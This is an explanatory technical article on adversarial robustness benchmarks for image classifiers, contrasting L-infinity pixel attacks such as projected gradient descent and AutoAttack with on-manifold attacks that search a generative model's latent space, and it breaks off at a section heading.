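# On-manifold attacks and what adversarial robustness benchmarks measure

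## Robustness scores, data manifolds and the question

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Researchers have studied it most in image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes such as "cat" or "truck". The usual test lets an attacker change every pixel by an amount too small to notice, and counts how many pictures the classifier still gets right. An on-manifold attack instead searches for errors among the pictures that a generative model (a program trained to produce realistic images) can output. The attacked picture may show a different pose, colour or texture, and many of its pixels may differ greatly from the original.

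### Adversarial examples and the L-infinity limit

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that someone could alter a neural network's prediction almost at will by making a carefully chosen, imperceptible change to a test image. Many of the altered images also caused errors in networks with a different number of layers or different training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) added that much simpler linear classifiers have the same problem, so depth alone cannot be the cause.

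To measure adversarial robustness, researchers must first choose a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and may change. For images, the most common choice is the L-infinity limit. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest difference between any two corresponding numbers. An L-infinity attack with limit epsilon may change all the numbers, but none by more than epsilon.

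The usual epsilon for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 of the brightness range. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so an attacker can change a red value of 120 to anything between 112 and 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the range in either direction. The attacker can change every value independently, which allows a vast number of combinations, but the limit rules out some ordinary changes. Sliding a sharp black-and-white edge sideways by one pixel changes the values along it by 255, about 32 times the limit, although most people would not notice the shift.

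The standard method for finding a harmful change within the limit is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack. Starting from the image, or from a random point close to it, the attacker repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

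Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output of the classifier with parameters $\theta$ moves away from the correct label $y$. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each colour value increases the loss, and the attacker moves every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases it. The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ then pulls back any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original image or outside the valid range. The steps climb the loss, so the "descent" in the method's name refers to the negative of the loss. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical setting during training, ten steps of 2/255 each.

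Mądry and colleagues also wrote attack and defence as a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_{\infty}\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the change $\delta$ that increases the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimization by finding parameters that keep the average loss low under those changes. Adversarial training approximates the solution by attacking each batch of training images with projected gradient descent and then training on the altered images. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on single images, the final losses were tightly clustered. They therefore conjectured that a network that withstands projected gradient descent will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients.

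Any assurance this gives covers only the changes included in the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues chose the L-infinity limit as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and they called fuller notions of similarity an important direction for later work. The formula does not depend on that choice, so the same method can train against a different set of changes, as on-manifold adversarial training does.

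### How a benchmark produces its score

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every change the threat model allows. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) states that the problem is NP-hard (no fast general method is known) even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead report the share of images on which a particular attack failed. That figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed where the first one did not.

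The bound can be very loose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated results to the use of projected gradient descent with a fixed step size and an unsuitable loss. One CIFAR-10 classifier produced output scores so extreme that the gradient came out as zero for almost every colour value, which left the attack without a direction to follow. Dividing the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the classifier's decisions, was enough to expose the classifier's weakness.

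Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence and leaves the user no settings to tune:

- a version of projected gradient descent that halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- the same method with a loss that rescaling cannot distort, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the classifier, up to 5,000 times per image.

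Each attack runs only on the images where the earlier attacks failed to fool the classifier, so an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein tested the ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 classifiers the drop exceeded 10%.

RobustBench, the public leaderboard that grew out of this work, admits only classifiers that have usable gradients, give the same answer every time and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often stop standard attacks from working without becoming much harder to fool. The rules also narrow the range of defences on the leaderboard. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) explains that the competitive entries all rely on adversarial training.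 Defences that first clean the image with a diffusion model, a generator that works by removing noise step by step, usually depend on randomness and so fall outside the rules.

The top entry on the CIFAR-10 table for the 8/255 limit has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained this classifier on 300 million synthetic images and reported its robust accuracy, rounded, as 74% in 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. RobustBench lists an ordinary classifier with no adversarial training at 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack. The early entry from Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, almost 30 points below the top entry. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that scores will level off near 90%.

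Small differences between the top scores deserve little weight. MeanSparse, an add-on to the leading classifier, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. A further attack, which works around operations that block the gradient, cut this to 73.10%, below the score of the classifier it builds on. A defence with a "neural ODE" block fell further, from 71.28% to 64.20%, when evaluators added adversarial images made for its underlying classifier. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names MeanSparse as the most robust model because it uses only the AutoAttack column. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues) reports 74.97% for a large vision transformer that is not on the leaderboard. That figure may well hold up, but it too rests on AutoAttack alone.

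Even a tight bound describes the classifier at only one epsilon. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied epsilon and found that on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, all ten models they compared moved at least two places in the rankings under L-infinity attacks. Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel's 98 robust CIFAR-10 models average 87.49% on these images, about 7.6 points below ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design. A fair comparison under any new attack therefore has to report how many images each classifier got wrong before the attack.

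Croce and colleagues call robustness to small pixel changes "necessary but not sufficient". They mention changes of colour, spatial distortions and limits in a network's latent space as alternative threat models.

### The data manifold and the learned one

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and choosing them at random almost always produces static. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional set, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible images. The manifold's dimension is the number of independent ways an image can change and still look natural, such as the dog turning its head, the light getting warmer or the camera moving closer.

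Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated this dimension for the CIFAR-10 classes. A method based on the distances between neighbouring images gave about 20, and one based on how the variance spreads over directions gave about 10. The neighbour method tends to come out too low unless the sample is enormous, so 20 is better read as a floor. Still, the true value could be ten times larger and remain a small fraction of 3,072. (Salvatore and colleagues also use the phrase "perceptual manifold", but for a different object: every input, static included, that a network confidently assigns to a class. For an ordinary classifier that set has about 3,060 dimensions.)

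Nobody can write down the data manifold, so experimenters approximate it with a generative model. The model $G$ takes a latent code $z$, a list of numbers usually much shorter than the image, and turns it into an image $G(z)$. Nearby codes tend to give similar images, and moving the code in some direction may rotate an object or thicken the strokes of a handwritten digit. The images $G$ can produce make up the learned manifold. An on-manifold attack changes $z$, usually by no more than a latent budget $\eta$, and uses $G$ to turn the new code into an image.

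The learned manifold misses some natural images and includes some unnatural ones. A real photograph may have no latent code that reproduces it exactly, and the generator's closest match, called the reconstruction, may lose a whisker or smear the background. Other codes produce objects with missing parts, or something halfway between a cat and a dog. If the classifier fails on one of those, the error may reflect a flaw in the generator more than one in the classifier. In experiments, "on-manifold" means on the learned manifold, so the quality of the generator limits how reliable the results can be.

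### On-manifold, semantic and unrestricted

Papers often use these three words as if they meant the same thing. They answer different questions about an attacked image.

| Term | What it describes | Needs a generative model? | Limits pixel change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity attack | How far each colour value may move | No | Yes |
| On-manifold attack | Where the candidate images come from | Yes | No |
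| Semantic change | What differs, in words a person would use, with the class unchanged | No | No |
| Unrestricted adversarial example | The outcome: people label the image correctly and the model does not | No | No |

On-manifold, semantic and unrestricted adversarial examples do not always coincide. Tilting a photograph in an editing program is a semantic change, but the generator may be unable to produce the tilted version. A small change to the latent code may alter only the grain of a background, which is an on-manifold change but not a semantic one in any useful sense. A larger change may turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. That image is also on the learned manifold, but 8 is now the correct label, so a classifier's switch from 3 to 8 does not make it a valid adversarial example. A photograph of a real cat that a classifier labels as a dog is an unrestricted adversarial example, and producing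 it requires no generator.

*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing unrestricted examples on people, criticizes a "lack of precision" in how papers discuss them. Its definition is narrower than the one in the table because it requires an original image for comparison and requires the changes to be imperceptible. It counts attacks with a latent budget as unrestricted in spirit, since the budget keeps the image near the data manifold without restricting the pixels. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) stresses that even an unrestricted attack has to preserve the meaning of the original image.

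The word "geometric" is also ambiguous. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* uses it for distance between pixels, whereas *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) uses it for distance between latent codes. The latter also makes a distinction that others do not clearly make, measuring robustness to latent distance separately from robustness to "concept flips", which are changes to the set of named attributes present.

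### The question

A classifier at the top of RobustBench correctly classifies roughly three in four CIFAR-10 test images when AutoAttack can change every colour value by up to 8/255. Does that score help predict how well the classifier handles an object that turns, changes colour or takes on a different texture? It might, since Croce and colleagues cite work in which training against small pixel changes also helped with kinds of change not included in training. But the training objective covers only changes within that L-infinity limit, and a semantic change can lie far outside it.

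The other, practical half of the question is which test would distinguish a defence that resists pixel noise from one that resists meaningful changes and one that resists both. A single robust accuracy cannot do this, and neither can a single on-manifold attack if its generator produces images that people would also mislabel. The evidence on both halves concerns image classifiers and does not carry over directly to language models, since text has no pixel changes to limit and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

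## How an attack searches a learned manifold

Like projected gradient descent, most on-manifold attacks use the gradient of a loss and usually limit the search, but they change the latent code instead of the pixel values.

Some methods also add material from outside the generator to the generated image, such as pixel noise or part of a real photograph. The added material may then cause the classifier's mistake, so counting these hybrids as on-manifold attacks in a test can make a weakness to pixel noise look like a weakness to meaningful changes.

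### Moving the code of a real image

The most direct version comes from Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. An encoder $E$ first turns a test image $x$ with label $y$ into its latent code $z = E(x)$. The attacker then looks for the shift $\zeta$ that raises the loss most:

$$\max_{\zeta}\; L\big(f(G(z+\zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_{\infty} \le \eta$$

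Here $f$ is the classifier, and the constraint limits the change in each coordinate of the code to the latent budget $\eta$. The attacked image is $G(z+\zeta)$, the generator's output for the shifted code.

To find $\zeta$, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the code, which the chain rule supplies:

$$\nabla_{\zeta} L = J_G(z+\zeta)^{\top}\, \nabla_x L$$

The last factor is the pixel gradient that projected gradient descent uses. The matrix $J_G$ records how much each colour value changes when each latent coordinate changes. Multiplying the pixel gradient by the transpose of $J_G$ gives, for each latent coordinate, the total effect on the loss of the pixel changes that coordinate causes. A noise pattern that no change to the code can produce contributes nothing to this total. Stutz and colleagues used ten-number codes for 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, so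 their attacker searches ten directions, compared with 784 for a pixel attacker.

The attack ran up to 40 steps of Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each coordinate, and stopped as soon as the predicted label changed. After each step, it pulled any coordinate of the perturbation $\zeta$ that exceeded $\eta = 0.3$ back to the limit. It also kept every coordinate of the code between −2 and 2. The generator's training pushes codes towards a standard normal distribution, under which about 95% of values fall in that range, and codes far outside it may decode into nonsense. The pixel attack in the same experiments also had a limit of 0.3, but that was 0.3 of the brightness range, while the limit on $\zeta$ was about 0.3 standard deviations of a latent coordinate, so the limits can't be used to judge which attack is stronger.

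A small shift of the code does not by itself preserve the class. Stutz and colleagues therefore define an on-manifold adversarial example by two conditions, which together match what this literature elsewhere calls a valid example:

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \;\text{ for every } y' \neq y$$

The probabilities $p$ refer to the true data distribution. The classifier has to be wrong while the original label remains the most probable under $p$. Nobody can compute $p$ for natural images, so the attack instead uses a separate generator for each class. A generator trained only on 8s should produce an 8 from any reasonable code.

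Each of these generators is a VAE-GAN, which combines an encoder and a decoder with a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Training rewards the decoder for reproducing the original image and for fooling the discriminator. The attacker has to know an image's true label to pick the right generator, but a benchmark supplies a label for every test image. Training a generator for each class takes more compute as the number of classes grows, since CIFAR-10 would need ten generators and ImageNet a thousand.

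A single generator for all classes would be simpler than one per class. Stutz and colleagues tried this and reduced $\eta$ to 0.1 as a precaution, but some attacked images still crossed into another class. With separate generators, typical changes included removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

They also built a dataset with an exact generator, a fixed formula that shifts, shears, scales and rotates the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. The attacker searches over the formula's settings. Unlike with natural photographs, the learned manifold and the data manifold are the same set, so a misclassified letter can't be caused by a badly trained generator.

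Every attack of this type outputs the reconstruction $G(E(x))$ when $\zeta$ is zero, and the reconstruction may differ from the test image. If the classifier misclassifies the reconstruction, the attack counts as a success before the search has begun. Anyone running such an attack should record the classifier's prediction on both the reconstruction and the original.

### Synthesising an image from scratch

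Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, generate adversarial images without starting from a test image. Their generator, an AC-GAN, takes a random code and a class label and produces a new image of that class, so one generator covers all classes. They train a second network $c$, the auxiliary classifier, alongside it to predict the class of real and generated images.

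The attacker chooses a source class, which people should see in the image, and a target class, which the classifier should output. The attacker then draws a random code $z^0$ with $m$ coordinates and looks for a code $z$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_2$$

with the three terms

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid G(z, y_{\text{source}}))$$

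$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \eta,\; 0\}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log c(y_{\text{source}} \mid G(z, y_{\text{source}}))$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_0$ does the attacking. It falls as the classifier under attack becomes more confident in the target class.

$\mathcal{L}_1$ is a soft latent budget. A coordinate can move up to $\eta$ from its starting value without penalty, and beyond that the penalty is proportional to the excess. A coordinate can therefore move past $\eta$ if the gain in $\mathcal{L}_0$ outweighs the penalty, which the hard limit of Stutz and colleagues does not allow. There is no original image to stay close to, so the budget is there to keep the adversarial examples varied. Without it, the search might arrive at the same image from every starting code, leaving the attacker with one adversarial example per class.

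$\mathcal{L}_2$ is meant to preserve the label by requiring the auxiliary classifier to recognise the source class. This works only if $c$ and $f$ make different mistakes, as Song and colleagues hypothesise. If the two networks made the same mistakes, $\mathcal{L}_2$ would steer the search away from the errors it is supposed to find. Song and colleagues gave the term a weight of 100 on house numbers and faces and switched it off on handwritten digits, where only the label supplied to the generator preserves the class.

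To explain why a short move from $z^0$ should be enough to change the classifier's answer, Song and colleagues reuse an argument that earlier work made about pixels. If the classifier's score is roughly linear in the code, with slope $w_i$ in coordinate $i$, then moving every coordinate by $\eta$ in the harmful direction changes the score by about $\eta \sum_i |w_i|$. Each contribution may be small, but the sum grows with the number of coordinates.

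After 100 to 500 steps, depending on the dataset, the attacker checks whether the classifier outputs the wrong class. If it does not, the attacker draws a new $z^0$ and starts again, repeating until an image fools the classifier. Song and colleagues measure success as the share of these final images that people assign to the source class. This differs from one minus robust accuracy. Two classifiers could get the same score even if the attack works from one in two starting codes on the first and one in a thousand on the second, and only the number of restarts would distinguish them.

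The same work includes a noise-augmented version, which replaces the generator's output with

$$G(z, y) + \varepsilon_{\text{attack}} \tanh(\tau)$$

The variable $\tau$ contains one number for every colour value. Tanh squeezes each number to between −1 and 1, so the noise changes no colour value by more than $\varepsilon_{\text{attack}}$. This limit was 0.3 for handwritten digits and 0.03 for house numbers and faces, where it is very close to the commonly used 8/255 (about 0.031). The attacker optimises $z$ and $\tau$ together, so the noise-augmented version combines an on-manifold attack with an L-infinity attack of ordinary size. Its output generally lies off the learned manifold, and a misclassification alone is not enough to tell whether the code or the noise was responsible.

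Song and colleagues point out that the attack can even search through the noise term alone. If a lookup table of test images replaces the generator, and a very large $\lambda_1$ stops the code from moving, the attack becomes essentially projected gradient descent on pixels.

### Moving only named attributes

The coordinates of a VAE-GAN or AC-GAN code don't correspond to attributes with names, and a single step may change the stroke width, slant and background together. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues let the attacker change only attributes that a person could name. Their main tool is the Fader Network, an image editor for faces. It is trained to remove a chosen attribute, such as eyeglasses, from the encoded face, so the decoder has to get that attribute from a separate number. Changing this number adds or removes the glasses and ideally leaves the rest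 of the face unchanged.

Write $G(x, a)$ for the edited version of face $x$ with attribute values $a$. The attacker keeps the encoding of $x$ fixed and changes only $a$, to reduce

$$\ell(a) = \max\Big\{0,\; f(G(x,a))_y - \max_{t \neq y} f(G(x,a))_t\Big\}$$

The loss is the margin by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest wrong score, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. The published formula has the two scores in the opposite order, which would give a loss of zero for an image the classifier still gets right. The published algorithm runs until the loss is zero, so it would stop at once. Each round generates the edited face, passes it to the classifier, and sends the gradient back through both networks to $a$. The loop stops when the predicted class changes or after a set number of rounds.

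Joshi and colleagues built several versions for an attack on a classifier that labels faces as male or female:

- a Fader Network with one adjustable attribute, such as eyeglasses, age or nose shape;
- a Fader Network trained on three attributes at once;
- a cascade, in which one single-attribute network edits the output of another and the attacker optimises all the attribute values jointly;
- AttGAN, an editor with 13 attributes, of which the attacker moves five or six.

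The cascade exists because networks with several attributes are hard to train. Attributes overlap in real faces (age and hair colour, for example), and a network cannot separate them perfectly. The choice of attributes also has to suit the task. The AttGAN attacks could add a moustache, which is a questionable way to fool a gender classifier because people also use moustaches to judge gender.

The algorithm does not pull $a$ back towards its original value. The list of attributes limits the attack instead, since an attacker with three attributes can search only three directions. Joshi and colleagues trained a small classifier on noisy digits of 10 by 10 pixels and varied the number of directions the attacker could search from 0 to 50. The classifier's accuracy fell as the number rose. So a classifier that survives an attack on eyeglasses, age and nose shape has shown robustness to those three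 changes, but this is little evidence of robustness to changes in lighting or pose.

### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model gives the attacker more places to intervene because it generates an image over many steps. Starting from random noise $x_T$, a network estimates the noise in the current image at each step, and the sampler removes part of it, until a clean image $x_0$ remains. A class label or text prompt specifies what the image should show. The starting noise serves as the latent code, although it is far longer than the ten numbers of a VAE-GAN. An attacker can change this noise or push the partly denoised image in an adversarial direction at later steps.

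Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, do both. The attacker gives the diffusion model the true class $y$ and wants the classifier to answer $y_{\text{tar}}$. At every step the model first produces a slightly cleaner image $\bar{x}_{t-1}$ of class $y$, and the attacker then adds a push:

$$\tilde{x}_{t-1} = \bar{x}_{t-1} + s_a\,\sigma_t^2\, g_t, \qquad g_t = \nabla_{x} \log p_f(y_{\text{tar}} \mid x)\,\Big|_{x=\bar{x}_{t-1}}$$

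The gradient $g_t$ points towards images that the classifier $f$ is more likely to assign to the wrong class. Each push along this gradient is scaled by $\sigma_t^2$, the variance of the noise that the sampler adds at that step, so the pushes shrink as the image takes shape. The scale $s_a$, set to 0.3, controls their overall strength. After each push, the next denoising step pulls the image back towards looking like class $y$, and the two alternate until the image is complete. The attacker can also restrict the pushes to the final steps, which weakens the attack somewhat but improves image quality.

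When the steps are over, Huang and Tang improve the starting point and run the process again, for three cycles in all. They add noise to the finished image until it resembles a fresh $x_T$, and shift the result along the classifier's gradient. (The pseudocode differs slightly: it keeps the old starting noise and adds only the gradient.)

The attacker may also supply a real photograph as a reference. A technique called ScoreCAM then finds the regions that most support the true class and turns them into a mask $m$. At each step the attacker adds a matching amount of noise to the photograph and blends it in:

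$$x_{t-1} = \tilde{x}_{t-1} \odot (1 - m) + x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1} \odot m$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. By the last step the reference no longer contains noise, so wherever the mask is close to 1, the output consists of pixels from the original photograph. The attack therefore mainly changes areas that matter less to the classifier's correct answer. The output is a composite of the photograph and a generated image, and it need not lie on the learned manifold.

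Even without a reference, the output may not lie on the learned manifold. Many diffusion samplers add random noise at each step and could in principle produce almost any image, though most with vanishingly small probability. For such a sampler, "on the learned manifold" can only mean "reasonably probable under the model", and ScoreAdv sets no minimum probability. The later denoising steps tend to move the image back towards probable ones, but do not guarantee that the final image is probable.

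The attack in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) always starts from a test image. It uses Stable Diffusion, which denoises in a compressed space and then decodes the result into pixels. The attack finds the starting noise for the test image by running a deterministic sampler backwards, a procedure called DDIM inversion. The resulting latent $z_T$ decodes into a close match of the test image, but small changes to $z_T$ can visibly change the picture.

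Jiang and colleagues deal with this before the attack begins by fine-tuning the diffusion model on the single test image. They use LoRA, which trains only a small set of additional weights, and the standard diffusion loss, which penalises errors in predicting noise added to the image. Afterwards the model tends to return to this image even from a disturbed latent. They kept fine-tuning separate from the attack because a single objective that rewarded both resemblance and misclassification let the optimiser improve one by worsening the other.

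The attack then moves $z_T$ in a way that closely resembles projected gradient descent:

$$z_T \leftarrow \Pi\big(z_T + \mu\, \mathrm{sign}(m)\big)$$

Here $m$ is a running sum of normalised gradients, $\mu$ is a step size of 0.04, and $\Pi$ pulls the latent back into a ball of size 0.4 around its original value. The attack takes ten steps. If the limit applies to each coordinate separately, as the sign step suggests, ten steps of 0.04 can reach it but not exceed it, so the number of steps, rather than $\Pi$, limits how far the latent can move.

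Backpropagating the gradient through every denoising step takes a lot of memory. One version of the attack avoids this by treating the whole chain of steps as multiplication by a constant. The other recomputes intermediate results as needed, which is slower but gives the actual gradient.

Jiang and colleagues perturb the image during the last ten denoising steps, much as ScoreAdv does. An ordinary classifier isn't trained on half-denoised images, so its gradient on them is unreliable. The attack therefore gives the classifier an estimate of the finished image, and in the early, noisy steps it mixes in the original to make that estimate cleaner.

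Strictly speaking, the attack leaves the learned manifold in two ways. Fine-tuning changes the generator, so each test image gets its own manifold. The pushes also lead to images that even the fine-tuned model might not produce from any latent within the budget. A strict on-manifold attack would move only $z_T$ and use one unmodified model for all images.

Both diffusion attacks need gradients, but these can come from a classifier other than the target. The attacker optimises against this stand-in and hopes that the image also fools the target. Jiang and colleagues designed their method for this case. They average the gradient over intermediate images with random resizing, padding and brightness changes, to make the attack less dependent on features specific to the stand-in.

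### Adding a difference between two generator outputs

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, set out to remove the reconstruction error. They encode the test image as $z_s = E(x)$, search for another code $z$, and add only the difference between the two decoded images to the original:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x + G(z) - G(z_s)$$

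The "chord" in the title is the straight line between the points $G(z_s)$ and $G(z)$ on the learned manifold. When $z$ equals $z_s$, the difference between these points is zero and the output is exactly the test image, so blurring by the autoencoder cannot by itself make the attack succeed.

Let $R = x - G(z_s)$ be the detail that the reconstruction lost. Rearranging the formula gives $x_{\text{final}} = G(z) + R$, which is a generator output with that detail added back. Unless $R$ is zero, this image will usually lie off the learned manifold. The detail can also end up in the wrong place. For example, if $G(z)$ moves a dog's head to the left, the fine texture in $R$ stays where the head used to be.

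Khine and colleagues argue that the method doubles the search space. With a latent code of $k$ numbers, the set of all differences between two generator outputs has at most $2k$ dimensions, whereas the learned manifold has at most $k$. Their theorem is correct, but it lets both outputs vary. In an attack on a given image, one output stays fixed at $G(z_s)$, so the candidates form a shifted copy of the learned manifold, with at most $k$ dimensions. Any advantage over a strict on-manifold search more likely comes from starting exactly at the test image.

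The search itself needs no gradient from the classifier. It uses only the top-1 label, the single class name that the classifier returns for a query:

1. Move away from $z_s$ in a random direction until the label changes, then halve the interval repeatedly to find a code $z_b$ on the decision boundary, where the label flips.
2. Try many tiny random shifts $u_k$ around $z_b$. Count each as +1 if the resulting image fools the classifier and −1 if it does not, and average the shifts with these signs. The average approximates the direction that leads most directly across the boundary.
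3. Draw a semicircle with the line from $z_s$ to $z_b$ as its diameter, in the plane that contains this line and the estimated direction. Find a new boundary point on the semicircle by repeatedly halving the angle.
4. Repeat from the new point.

No point on the semicircle is farther from $z_s$ than $z_b$ is, so the latent change can shrink from round to round but never grow. The attack looks for the smallest latent change that works within a given number of queries, without a fixed latent budget. The version that aims for a particular wrong class may also need a short gradient-based adjustment of the starting code to reduce a cross-entropy loss, and top-1 labels alone do not provide that gradient.

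The results look more like pixel noise than a change of pose. On ImageNet photographs with a standard ResNet-50 classifier, the average L2 distance from the original (the square root of the summed squared differences) was 2.85 after 5,000 queries when any wrong class counted as success. Spread evenly over the image's 150,528 colour values, that is a change of about 2/255 each. The method also uses an autoencoder, which learns to compress images into codes and restore them, but this training does not ensure that a new code decodes into a realistic picture. A classifier that fails this attack has therefore not necessarily failed on a semantic change.

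An attack can work with labels alone without being a hybrid. Khine and colleagues compare their method with Latent-HSJA, which runs a similar boundary search in the latent space of StyleGAN2, a generator known for realistic faces. Latent-HSJA looks for the code closest to $z_s$ whose decoded image $G(z)$ fools the classifier, and it adds nothing to that image. Its drawbacks are that it inherits the reconstruction error and needs a generator suited to the type of image under attack.

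### Strict attacks and hybrids side by side

In the table, an attack counts as strictly on-manifold only if every candidate image is an unaltered output of one generator, which the attacker does not retrain for each image. "Gradients" means the attacker can compute how the classifier's output responds to small changes in its input.

| Method | What it holds fixed | Strictly on the learned manifold? | Starts from a test image? | Access to the classifier |
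|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | The class, through a separate generator for each; the code stays within $\eta$ | Yes | Yes | Gradients |
| Song and colleagues, basic | The class label given to the generator; a penalty keeps the code near a random start | Yes | No | Gradients |
| Song and colleagues, noise-augmented | As in the basic version, with a limit on the added pixel noise | No | No | Gradients |
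| Joshi and colleagues | The encoded face, apart from the named attributes | Yes | Yes | Gradients |
| ScoreAdv, by Huang and Tang | The class given to the diffusion model; with a reference, the regions that most support that class | No | Optional | Gradients, from the target or a stand-in; internal activations if there is a reference |
| Jiang and colleagues | The look of the test image, through fine-tuning; the starting latent stays within 0.4 | No | Yes | Gradients from a stand-in |
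| Khine and colleagues | The detail that the reconstruction lost | No | Yes | Top-1 label, when any wrong class will do |
| Latent-HSJA | Nothing outright; it minimises the distance from the original code | Yes | Yes | Top-1 label |

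## Why the two kinds of attack probe different weaknesses

Close to any one image the data manifold is almost flat, and the directions along which it extends form the tangent space at that image. Any small change $\delta$ to the image splits into a part $\delta_{\parallel}$ inside the tangent space and a part $\delta_{\perp}$ perpendicular to it. To a first approximation, the effect on a classifier's score $s$ splits the same way:

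$$s(x+\delta) - s(x) \;\approx\; \nabla s \cdot \delta_{\parallel} \;+\; \nabla s \cdot \delta_{\perp}$$

An L-infinity attack can use both the parallel and perpendicular terms, but for CIFAR-10 the tangent space has perhaps 20 dimensions out of 3,072, so nearly all the attacker's freedom is in the perpendicular term. An on-manifold attack can use only the parallel term, but it isn't limited to a small step. The manifold curves over longer distances, and the attacker follows it by changing the latent code.

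### A worked example with 100 coordinates

Suppose every image consists of 100 numbers. The first, $u$, is the class, either +1 or −1. The second, $v$, is a property that doesn't affect the class, such as colour. It is usually between −1 and 1 but occasionally reaches −5 or 5. The other 98 numbers, $w_1$ to $w_{98}$, are always zero. The data manifold is therefore two parallel lines, one for each class, and an attacker who must stay on it and keep the class the same can change only $v$.

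Two classifiers answer +1 when their score is positive and −1 when it is negative:

$$s_A = u + 0.5\sum_{i=1}^{98} w_i \qquad\qquad s_B = u + 0.3\,v$$

On natural data the sum in A's score is zero, so A is always right. B is wrong only when $v$ is more than 3.33 from zero in the direction that favors the wrong class. This rarely happens, so A and B would have nearly the same accuracy on an ordinary test set.

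Now let an L-infinity attacker change every number by up to 0.1. The largest shift in a linear score is again the limit times the sum of the absolute weights:

$$\text{A: } 0.1 \times (1 + 98 \times 0.5) = 5.0 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.1 \times (1 + 0.3) = 0.13$$

The attack shifts A's score by 5.0, of which the 98 blank coordinates contribute 4.9. A's score starts at a distance of 1 from zero, so the attack always succeeds, and any epsilon above 0.02 would have been enough. B's score starts at least 0.7 from zero whenever $v$ is within its usual range, so a shift of 0.13 doesn't change its answer.

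The on-manifold attacker leaves the blank coordinates unchanged but can set $v$ anywhere between −5 and 5, whereas the pixel attacker can change $v$ by only 0.1. For an image of class +1, setting $v = -5$ gives B a score of $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$. For class −1, setting $v = 5$ gives $+0.5$. B therefore misclassifies every image, while A is unaffected because its score does not depend on $v$.

Two further classifiers complete the set of possible outcomes:

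| Score | L-infinity attack, epsilon 0.1 | On-manifold attack, $v$ from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A: $u + 0.5\sum w_i$ | Always fooled | Never fooled |
| B: $u + 0.3v$ | Not fooled when $v$ is in its usual range | Always fooled |
| $u$ alone | Never fooled | Never fooled |
| $u + 0.3v + 0.5\sum w_i$ | Always fooled | Always fooled |

A good result under one attack does not imply a good result under the other. Real networks are not linear, and training may make some combinations of results common and others rare. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) credits Tanay and Griffin with a mathematical analysis of the linear case in 2016.

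### How spare dimensions make a classifier fragile

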